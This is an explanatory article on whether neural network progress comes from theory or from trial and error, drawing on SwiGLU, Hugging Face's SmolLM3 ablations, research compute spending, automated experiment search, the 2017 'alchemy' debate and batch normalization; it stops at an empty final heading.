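# Is neural network development guided by understanding or by trial and error?

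## What does the claim say, and what kinds of understanding does it concern?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers choose a fixed arrangement of simple operations, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers until the program does well on examples. These networks translate languages, write software and prove theorems, and they include the large language models behind chatbots. Developers have made them more capable year after year. Researchers disagree about how well anyone understands the trained networks, and about whether understanding has contributed much to the improvement.

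Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that understanding of neural networks "remains primitive". (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) They say that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory "plays little role" in daily practice. They add that large language models have arguably left the field with deeper mysteries than it had a decade or two ago. This is one of the bluntest statements of the pessimistic view, but the fourteen authors are mostly theorists acknowledging a weakness in their own field, and the rest of the paper argues that a mathematical theory of training is on its way.

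The complaint still applies to newer models. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, said that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviors as they would with ordinary software. Instead, he said, "you're sort of growing it." Axios also found that every leading laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

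### What developers choose and what training finds

A network takes in numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and puts out other numbers. For a language model, software first converts the text into numbers. Each layer consists of many small units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are the network's parameters. In an image model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. The edge detectors emerge as training adjusts the weights, without a programmer writing them.

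Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. They start with random ones. They then give the network a snippet of text, let it predict the next word, and measure how badly it did. That measure is the loss. The next step is to calculate, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

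new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of the loss at old θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training a language model means repeating the cycle of prediction and correction a very large number of times.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and its loss is (θ − 3)², which is smallest at θ = 3. Training starts from θ = 0, where the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule moves θ to 0.6, the loss drops to 5.76, and further steps bring θ closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1, θ jumps to 6, then back to 0, and keeps alternating between the two. With any larger rate, the jumps grow. Here a line of algebra gives the safe limit, but a real network can have billions of parameters that affect one another, and practitioners have mostly had to tune the learning rate by trying values.

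Developers choose the data, the loss, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and operations. They also choose the optimizer, the rule that turns measured error into changes to the parameters (gradient descent is the simplest), and the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the width of a layer. Training finds only the parameters. Language models go through a second stage, post-training, in which developers refine the model on selected examples or reward it for outputs they prefer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually alternate between applying a post-training technique and running tests until the results meet the specification.

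A company may keep its parameters from outsiders, but its own staff can read every one and record every activation, meaning the output of an internal component on a particular input. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity, because very many parts interact in nonlinear ways and nobody has yet found a simple description of the data. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a researcher's commentary on the paper, contrasts this with physics. Physicists found special cases such as Newton's second law before the more general laws, whereas deep learning researchers know the lowest-level law, the update rule, from the start but lack a higher-level account. Any neuroscientist would envy the full set of parameters and activations, as Quanta Magazine puts it, but nobody can look at those numbers and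 predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Three claims in one

The statement that developers work by trial and error because they do not understand their models makes three claims: understanding of the internals is weak, improvement proceeds by trial and error, and the weak understanding is the reason for the trial and error. Simon and colleagues' sentence joins the first two with a colon, as if trial and error were simply what primitive understanding looks like in practice.

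Developers could calculate how to improve a network while understanding little about its internals. Simon and colleagues describe mathematical work on how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, which lets developers tune a small network and carry the setting over to a large one. That work does not show what either network has learned to do. Lawrence Chan makes the same point as a criticism in *Quick paper review* (2026), where he argues that the theory Simon and colleagues propose offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network.

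It is also possible to understand how a network works and still develop it by trial and error. Researchers have found algorithmic structure inside small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so nine plus five makes two. Even with a complete account of how such a network adds, someone might still have to try six learning rates to see which one trained it fastest, because knowing how a trained network works is not enough to know how best to train it.

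The causal part of the claim can fail even if the other two parts hold. Deep learning experiments are unusually easy to design and repeat, and people who can test an idea in an afternoon will often do so whether or not they have a theory. Causation could also run the other way, with quick experimental success leaving researchers little reason to look for explanations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody develops ten at that price to find the best one. Convenience therefore explains trial and error well for small models but poorly at full scale, where a developer who could calculate the answer would surely do so.

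The causal part of the claim cannot be true by itself as a statement about what happened, because weak understanding cannot have caused anything unless it exists. But most people who make the claim also mean that developers would need fewer experiments if they had better understanding. This conditional could be true even in a field that already understood its models well and seldom guessed, and it needs different evidence. A survey of what researchers can explain is evidence about the first part of the claim, and a history of how improvements came about is evidence about the second. Only cases in which new knowledge replaced testing or led to a better model can support the conditional.

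### Training and its product

"Understanding" is ambiguous too. It can mean knowing why training produced this model rather than another, or knowing what the finished model computes when it answers a question. Simon and colleagues compare the study of training to physics and the study of finished networks to biology. They call their proposed theory of training *learning mechanics*. The counterpart to biology is the existing field of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a trained network by the computations inside it.

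OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which developers gained a good part of the first kind of understanding without needing the second. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was stronger in later models. Staff noticed that it was concentrated among users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared post-training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs on the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

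That did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Its explanation is that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to ordinary conversations, partly because the model's own outputs were used in further training. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI relied instead on a written instruction in its coding product.

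The investigation relied entirely on outputs, scores and training data. The account does not describe which components inside the model produce the goblins, or how, and the fix did not depend on knowing. The work is hard to classify as either blind trial and error or theory. A specific diagnosis led to a specific remedy, but the staff had no equation that would have predicted the goblins, and they learned what the reward was doing only after users had encountered them.

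Researchers can also understand how a trained network does a task better than they understand how it learned to do it. Interpretability researchers have identified procedures that language models use for simple tasks, such as retrieving a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. According to Simon and colleagues, the field has prioritized describing such mechanisms, and much work remains on how and why training forms them.

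The ambiguity makes it easy for people to talk past each other. Simon and colleagues are mainly concerned with training, and they see no unified scientific account of why it works. The worry that Axios reports is mainly about the trained network. Success in choosing learning rates does very little to address that worry, and a detailed analysis of a circuit inside the network may do very little to explain why training works.

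### Four grades of support

Even within one of these subjects, the choices and predictions developers rely on have very different kinds of support, so "understood" and "not understood" are too coarse. Four grades of understanding cover most of the range.

- A *tested guess* is a choice that developers keep because it did better in experiments, with no established reason why. The gated layer described below began as one.
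- An *empirical law* is a measured regularity that predicts new cases without a derivation from anything deeper. Loss falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and computation, and nobody yet knows why the curve has the shape it does.
- A *derived rule* is a prescription that researchers calculate from a mathematical model of training and then confirm by experiment, like the rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width.
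- A *guarantee* is a proved statement about what a particular model will or will not do. An example would be a proof that a given image classifier keeps its answer on a given photograph however anyone alters the pixels within a stated limit.

This order ranks statements by how much support they have, which doesn't determine how useful they are. Developers can use an empirical law to guide a very expensive training run, while a guarantee may concern something nobody was worried about. Simon and colleagues note that classical learning theory provided guarantees for simple systems, but that neural networks perform better than those proofs can explain. They want a theory that puts accurate predictions of average behavior ahead of proofs about the worst case.

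A choice can also gain support over time. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested a change to a standard component of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The component multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a simple function, and multiplies by a second table. Shazeer's gated versions also multiply the input by a third table and use the result to scale the function's output, entry by entry. He cut the width of the gated layers by a third so that every version had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of computation. On text held out from training, the standard version reached a loss of 1.677, while two gated versions, GEGLU and SwiGLU, reached lower losses of 1.633 and 1.636. Repeated shorter runs had already shown a gap of about 0.05, with run-to-run variation of 0.01 or less, so the improvement is unlikely to be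 due to luck. Shazeer attributed the designs' success, "as all else, to divine benevolence", and offered no explanation for why they worked.

Gated layers, especially SwiGLU, became standard in open language models while the reason for their advantage remained unclear. Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly explained it in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. The loss can be like a valley, steep across and nearly flat along its length. The steep direction limits the size of a safe step, as the one-parameter example showed, and such small steps make slow progress along the flat direction. The condition number measures this imbalance, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For a two-layer network with *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, Lyu and colleagues calculated a condition number on the order of *n/d* without the gate and *n/d*²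 with it. In their experiments, which included GPT-2, a small language model, gating made little difference to the gap between performance on training data and on new data, which suggests that it mostly makes training faster.

The proof assumes random inputs and a simplified regime in which the parameters hardly move from their starting values. Simon and colleagues regard that regime as unrealistic in an important respect, because a network in it does not develop new internal features as real ones do. SwiGLU now has some theoretical support in addition to test results, but it is still not a rule derived from theory, because the proof covers a much simpler network than the ones in use and came after developers had already chosen SwiGLU.

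## How do developers find improvements today?

Reports on new language models usually list only the design choices that worked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and releases open models, also described the failures and costs in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), its account of training a 3-billion-parameter language model called SmolLM3. SmolLM3 is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, but developers of much larger models follow a similar procedure. For example, the makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, tested some of their choices on a model with 3 billion.

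Reasoning alone isn't enough to make decisions about architecture and data, the staff write. For example, training on a vast archive of scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models in practice, and it can make small ones worse, even though the papers seem like excellent training material. The staff think this is because papers are highly specialized and written in a narrow academic style. That explanation is plausible, but it was also plausible that the papers would help.

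### From baseline to final run

Developers start from a baseline, an existing design that already performs well. Qwen's first models used the architecture of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 started from Llama 2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 started from SmolLM2. A baseline reflects thousands of experiments by other people, but also any choices that nobody has re-examined. Llama 1, 2 and 3 and DeepSeek's first three versions all use the same three settings for AdamW, the most common optimizer. Hugging Face's staff warn that a published learning rate may be one that a team picked early and never revisited.

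The next step is a series of ablations, each of which changes or removes one component and leaves everything else alone, so that any difference in the result should come from that component. The team's rule was to change nothing without a test. Most of its architecture tests used a model with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each run used eight H100 chips for about a day and a half. The team compared both the losses and the scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, because loss alone can mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable.

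Several tests concerned attention, the part of a transformer that lets it use information from earlier words. Attention has parallel units called heads, each of which normally stores its own data about every earlier word.

| Choice | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attention data | 32 heads with separate data, or groups of heads that share it | Groups of 2, 4 or 8 roughly matched separate data; groups of 16 or 32 did clearly worse |
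| Word tables | One table for both reading and producing words, or two | One table did about as well with 18% fewer parameters |
| Word order | Position signals in every layer, or in three layers out of four | No clear difference on short texts |
| Packed documents | Attention across unrelated documents in one training sequence, or only within each document | Almost no difference on short texts |
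| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 | The highest made the loss shoot up, the lowest was slow, and the middle two were comparable |

Many of these results were ties, and the team adopted several of the changes anyway, for reasons the test did not cover. Sharing attention data, for example, saves memory when people use the model. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would need 4 gigabytes if every head kept separate data and 1 gigabyte if groups of four shared it. The team could calculate this saving, but it had to run an experiment to find out whether sharing would make the model worse. This is trial and error only in a limited sense, because the team knew exactly what it hoped to gain.

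Developers then run a larger test on the changes that pass. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the team tested every architectural change on a model with the full 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, about 1% of the final amount. In the team's experience, developers can safely discard a change that hurts a small model, but they need a longer trial before relying on one that helps.

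Some of Hugging Face's results contradicted what the team had read. A 2024 study recommended that code make up 25% of the training data, because code seemed to improve general reasoning as well as programming. When the team tried that share, scores on English tests of knowledge and common sense fell significantly. Scores with 10% code were no better than with none, and the team included code only because it wanted a model that could program. Extra books and other long documents, which ought to help a model handle long texts, brought no improvement over the ordinary mixture. Muon, a newer optimizer, beat AdamW at 1 billion parameters once the team tuned it. At 3 billion, its training runs diverged more often, meaning the loss rose out of control, and the team went back to AdamW.

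The final run, on 384 chips and 11 trillion tokens, went wrong within hours. Processing speed fell sharply because the storage system kept evicting parts of the data. Staff moved the data, but the speed still dropped repeatedly. They traced the drops to software that built an index whose size grew with the planned number of training steps. Short tests had involved too few steps to expose the problem. The replacement software read long documents straight through, so one bad file could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump. Staff had to reshuffle all the data to fix this.

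The worst fault appeared two days after the relaunch, at about 1 trillion tokens. The loss was falling normally, but SmolLM3 was scoring below the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 at the same stage. The team had tested almost everything except the code that split each layer between two chips. They trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The code had given both chips the same random numbers for their starting parameters instead of different ones. The team fixed the error within a day and started the run again. The 3-billion-parameter ablations had used the same faulty code, but their results had looked sensible because the fault affected every model being compared.

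In SmolLM3's basic training, the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, or 63% of the computation. More than 100 ablations took 115,200 GPU-hours, and the restart and debugging took 46,080. These figures exclude the post-training that turned the model into an assistant.

### What one-at-a-time testing misses

A team with ten yes-or-no choices to make has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible designs. At 290 GPU-hours a run, testing them all would take about 297,000 GPU-hours, more than SmolLM3's entire main run. Testing the baseline and then each change alone takes eleven runs, or about 3,200 GPU-hours.

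Eleven runs are enough only if each change has the same effect regardless of the others. For example, changes A and B might each raise the loss by 0.01 alone but lower it by 0.03 together. A team that tested them one at a time would reject both. Testing all 45 pairs as well would bring the total to 56 runs, which a team could manage at this size, but it would still miss any effect that needs three changes at once. Real choices also tend to have more than two options.

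Hugging Face dealt with this by testing changes one at a time. When a change helped, or did no harm and offered some other benefit, the team added it to the baseline before testing the next one. The team can catch a new change that clashes with an earlier one this way, but would never discover A and B, and the outcome can depend on the order of the tests. The staff advise starting with the changes that other developers have tested most. They also trained a model with three of their changes together to look for harmful combinations, and found none.

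Interactions with other settings can spoil a comparison between optimizers. If a team runs Muon and AdamW at the same learning rate, it may learn only which one that rate suits, so it needs to search for good settings for each optimizer separately. Even then, the result can depend on something nobody meant to test. The SmolLM3 team suspects that the faulty splitting code contributed to Muon's failures at 3 billion parameters, but has not confirmed this. A programming error may therefore have contributed to the choice of AdamW for SmolLM3.

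A model's size can also change the result. The Chinese company MiniMax had good early results in small models with a form of attention that needs less computation. In larger models it found "clear deficits" in multi-step reasoning, and it returned to ordinary attention for its M2 model. The weakness had not shown up on the benchmarks in use when MiniMax tested the small models. Scaling laws help developers choose a model's size and starting values for some settings, but developers still need to test changes in larger models.

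### How much computation goes into exploration

Larger companies seldom publish accounts like Hugging Face's. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three such companies' spending on research computation went to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The share was an estimated 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

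When the two Chinese companies went public in January 2026, they disclosed twelve months of spending on research computing, which came to $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each model's training required, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed that training achieves in practice, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on a single video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound.

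OpenAI's total of about $5 billion is less certain. It comes from press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI had to assume how many years of research costs one of the reported figures covered. OpenAI's computing power has also grown since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it quadrupled during 2025 and that roughly half of that year's computation went to research and training, but does not separate out the final runs.

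The other 77% to 90% of the spending covers experiments at various scales, but also basic research, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate, so not all of it goes to trial and error. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher than their share of the spending. Better understanding could save at most this 77% to 90% by making experiments unnecessary, but nobody outside these companies knows how much of it pays for guesses.

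SmolLM3's 63% looks very different, partly because the team was extending a recipe it already had. Denain and Wu expected something similar of companies behind the leaders, because they can copy what works and skip much of the exploration. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### How SwiGLU became standard

The gated layers that Shazeer credited to divine benevolence were a successful guess that built on an existing idea. He compared five gated versions with three ungated ones, and all five reached a lower loss than any of the three. One gated version applied no function to the gate and only multiplied two transformed copies of the input. It still achieved about two-thirds of the best version's improvement over the standard layer, so most of the benefit apparently came from the multiplication rather than the particular function.

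*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) re-tested GEGLU and confirmed the earlier result, reporting a final loss of 1.807 against 1.865 for the standard transformer. Other substitutions in the same test made the model worse, including two ungated functions that raised the loss to 1.942 and 1.967.

SwiGLU then spread to PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Hugging Face lists two exceptions: Google's Gemma 2 uses GEGLU, and Nvidia uses an ungated function. In Shazeer's results, GEGLU beat SwiGLU by 0.003, far less than the variation between runs, so the popularity of SwiGLU in particular may be little more than convention.

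Researchers have since offered at least two explanations for gating's success. Lyu and colleagues argue that it speeds up training, as described earlier. In *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, Queiruga (2026) argues that a gated layer can represent smooth functions more accurately with the same number of parameters.

Imagine fitting a curve by cutting its range into *n* pieces, each of width *h* = 1/*n*. A standard layer whose units replace negative values with zero can draw a straight line across each piece. The line misses the bend in the curve, which leaves an error proportional to *h*². A gated unit multiplies two straight-line functions, and (*ax* + *b*)(*cx* + *d*) contains an *x*² term, so it can follow the bend as well. What remains is an error proportional to *h*³. The number of parameters, *P*, grows in proportion to *n*:

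standard layer: error ∝ 1/*P*²
gated layer: error ∝ 1/*P*³

Doubling the parameters should therefore cut the error to a quarter in the standard layer and to an eighth in the gated one. Queiruga trained small networks of both kinds to fit a single smooth curve and measured exponents of 2.18 and 3.12, close to the predicted 2 and 3. The gated layer's advantage shrank on problems with more inputs, and it disappeared on a dataset of California house prices with eight inputs, where both kinds of layer had an exponent of 0.09.

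Queiruga also used the theory to design a new layer, which multiplies three transformed copies of the input instead of two. He hoped for an exponent of 4 and measured about 3.5, which was still better than the gated layer. Unlike with SwiGLU, the explanation came before the test. But he tested the layer on only one curve, with a shallow network. He cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, because the functions they learn may not be smooth enough to benefit and the extra multiplications could make training harder.

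The two explanations are compatible. Both start from the multiplication, which fits Shazeer's result for the version with no function on the gate. Neither explanation shows how much the effect it describes contributes in a large language model. In August 2026 researchers were still testing which properties of SwiGLU matter. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* compares a gate that keeps growing as its input grows with one that does not, to test whether the layer needs that growth.

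### When AI systems run the search

Developers have begun to use AI for part of this testing. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where a program can score the answers. According to Google Cloud, language models write altered versions of a piece of code, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm modeled on evolution picks the versions to start the next round with.

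Google DeepMind (2025) applied its coding agent AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices for the Gemini models. The new version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The automated experiments took days, whereas experts would have needed weeks. The kernel still does the same multiplication, so the improvement sped up training without changing the model's design.

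Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the same kind of search to improve training itself. Fortune (2026) reported that his system, autoresearch, let a coding agent experiment on a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, training took 11% less time. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code well. The agent may edit only one file, and the system automatically keeps or discards each change.

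These systems use past experiments or published research to guide their work, rather than relying only on random changes. Karpathy's agent reads the history of its experiments before planning the next one. It found a missing scale factor in a normalization step, which a careful engineer might have spotted by reading the code. Another system, DeepEvolve, searches the research literature before it changes a program. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports improvements over the starting algorithms on nine scientific benchmarks, and its ablations and case studies indicate that the literature search guided the designs.

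Autoresearch nevertheless accepts a change purely on its score, without requiring an explanation of why it helped. The 20 improvements are therefore tested guesses, as SwiGLU was in 2020, whatever reasoning led to them. About 680 of the 700 experiments produced nothing worth keeping, so the agent's expectations were a poor guide to what would work. To find out how much its reasoning contributed, someone could compare it with a program that makes random edits over the same number of runs, or ask the agent to predict each result in advance. Stronger models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments and may well succeed more often.

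People still had to decide what to score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible performance. The researchers typically began with a small run, checked the results on measures the search had not been optimizing, and worked out why those results lagged behind the optimized scores before launching a larger run.

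Automation saves researchers' time, but each experiment still needs computation. Autoresearch runs about twelve experiments an hour because each takes only a few minutes. Seven hundred runs of the size Hugging Face used for its architecture tests would take about 200,000 GPU-hours, nearly three-quarters as much as SmolLM3's main run. At that size, the choice of experiments still matters a great deal, whether a developer or an agent makes it.

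## Why was machine learning compared to alchemy, and how did others reply?

Researchers were arguing about this way of working well before anyone automated it. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, for a paper they had written a decade earlier. In the acceptance speech, which the two had planned together, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy."

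Rahimi meant the comparison partly as praise. Alchemists made real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as saying they thought leeches were a fine way to cure diseases. A glassmaker's recipe works even if the theory behind it is false, but the theory does harm when someone relies on it in an untried case.

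Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service. He objected to it in systems that govern health care or influence elections, which he wanted people to build on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge". But doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because controlled trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Rahimi's argument therefore also needs the premise that the tests researchers run on neural networks are too weak to replace an explanation.

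### A network that should have been easy to train

Much of the speech was about gradient descent. Rahimi and Recht took a two-layer network with no nonlinear function between the layers, so it could only multiply its input by a table of numbers. They trained it to reproduce another such table. Textbook linear algebra can solve this problem directly, but gradient descent stalled before it reached a minimum.

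The target was badly conditioned, meaning that it stretched some inputs vastly more than others. Suppose it multiplies one input by 1 and another by 0.00001, which gives a condition number of 100,000. For each input the network has to find two weights, *a* and *b*, whose product equals the target *s*:

loss = (*s* − *ab*)²

If *a* and *b* are roughly equal, the curvature of the loss near the solution is proportional to *s*, so it is 100,000 times greater for the first input than for the second. If the learning rate is low enough to be safe for the first, each step removes at most 0.002% of the remaining error in the second. Halving that error takes about 35,000 steps.

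The target in the speech had a condition number of 10²⁰, which a colleague thought suspiciously high. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) reported similar behavior at 10⁵. They also withdrew part of another example, in which a change in how software rounded numbers had ruined someone's training run. The cause turned out to be a bug that rounded one of the optimizer's settings from 0.999 to 1, which led to divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht stood by two other cases, in which adding numbers in a different order sent gradient descent to a very different solution.

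Rahimi and Recht concluded from the demonstration that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or a variant of it can fit them, so the designs that remain are the ones that suit the optimizer. A faster optimizer may then do worse on new data, and nobody can study the model and the optimizer separately. The demonstration doesn't show that gradient descent is a bad way to train real networks, which plainly do train.

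### The replies

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had helped invent the networks used for images, answered the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers nearly always build a thing before anyone understands it. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the theory of flight. He added that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance.

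LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. He said researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, even though it did in practice. They turned to methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The methods he dismissed included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the speakers, whose award was for a paper on random features.

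In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. "Math for math's sake won't help," he wrote. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that experienced people could use to teach what they knew. LeCun had built his intuition through an enormous number of experiments, whereas newcomers saw only whole models that worked for no evident reason. Rahimi and Recht likewise said that rigor mostly meant better experiments, like those physicists run to isolate a cause. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention".

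LeCun's history is therefore a good answer to people who would reject a method until someone proves it works, but Rahimi and Recht weren't asking for that. In 2018, according to Live Science, Rahimi and several colleagues suggested that researchers run ablations, as the SmolLM3 team later did, and basic sanity tests on the results. Ablations show which parts help, but they seldom show why.

In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár accepted methods that lack a theory, but not careless evaluation. Getting a new idea to work involves many failed attempts, and researchers then report the version that looks best. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A reported success is weaker evidence than it seems when nobody counts the attempts. If a team tries 20 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck,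 there is a 64% chance that at least one will look good.

Huszár had also found theoretical faults in two published methods, and reviewers had replied that both did well on real problems. One commenter argued that a method must be correct if it had won a competition. Huszár thought it was a problem if a method worked for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave, because a good score doesn't confirm their explanation.

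In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak conceded that LeCun was right about practical goals, but argued that someone seeking understanding can sensibly start with the cases that are easiest to study and work outward. The two-layer linear network is a good example because a researcher can work out exactly what gradient descent does to it, even though nobody would deploy it. Barak also compared cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. This precedent is less reassuring than the telescope, because a cipher can appear to work until somebody breaks it.

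People often cite an argument by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in support of LeCun, although it concerns a different kind of knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claimed that 70 years of AI research favor general methods that can exploit more computation, chiefly search and learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

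Sutton warns against relying on knowledge of the task, such as how people play chess. A rule for setting the learning rate is knowledge about the learning method, and it helps developers use more computation, as he recommends. He does say that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, which someone could also use as an argument against theorists. But even in his example of computer vision, the winning networks kept some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

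### Batch normalization as a test case

In his speech, Rahimi complained that nobody understood batch normalization, a technique nearly everyone used. He and Recht later explained that he had meant to add that it works amazingly well, but panicked on stage and left the sentence out. Researchers have since tested the original explanation for batch normalization, so it is a good case for judging the dispute.

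A network processes its training examples in batches. For each unit, batch normalization computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's outputs across the batch, and replaces each output *x* with

γ × (*x* − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are two more parameters for training to adjust. If a unit puts out 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the outputs become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before γ and β apply.

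*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a technique of the same name that let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that training is slowed because each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing as those layers train. They called this change *internal covariate shift* and said that normalization reduces it.

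In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by making the inputs to later layers more stable. They trained three versions of an image network: a plain one, one with batch normalization, and one that added random noise after each normalization. The noise shifted and rescaled the outputs differently at every training step, so later layers received less stable inputs than in the plain network. If stability explained the benefit, the noisy network should have lost it, but it trained almost as well as the normalized network and much better than the plain one. The same noise prevented the plain network from training at all.

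They also tried a broader definition of the shift, measuring how much each layer's gradient changed once the earlier layers had updated. Networks with batch normalization had at least as much of this shift as plain networks without it. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the plain version had almost none. In the normalized version, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, yet it still trained better.

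Santurkar and colleagues, who cited the speech and thanked both speakers for comments, proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. On a rough surface, the gradient at one point may be a poor guide even a short distance away. On a smooth one, developers can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along the direction of a step in the normalized network. For a single normalized layer, with γ and β held fixed, they also proved that

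(slope with normalization)² ≤ (γ/σ)² × [(slope without)² − two terms that are never negative]

where the slopes are those of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs.

The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. The noise experiment directly disrupted the supposed cause and left the benefit almost intact. The case for smoothness rests on measurements and on a proof about one layer at one moment of training. Still, other ways of normalizing also smoothed the loss and trained about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalization. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) presents a theory that normalization also limits how sharply a network's output can vary, which would explain why it helps on new data.

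The old explanation is still taught. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as having to adjust to inputs that keep changing. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives both accounts but favors smoothness because it is easier to test.

### Transformers without normalization

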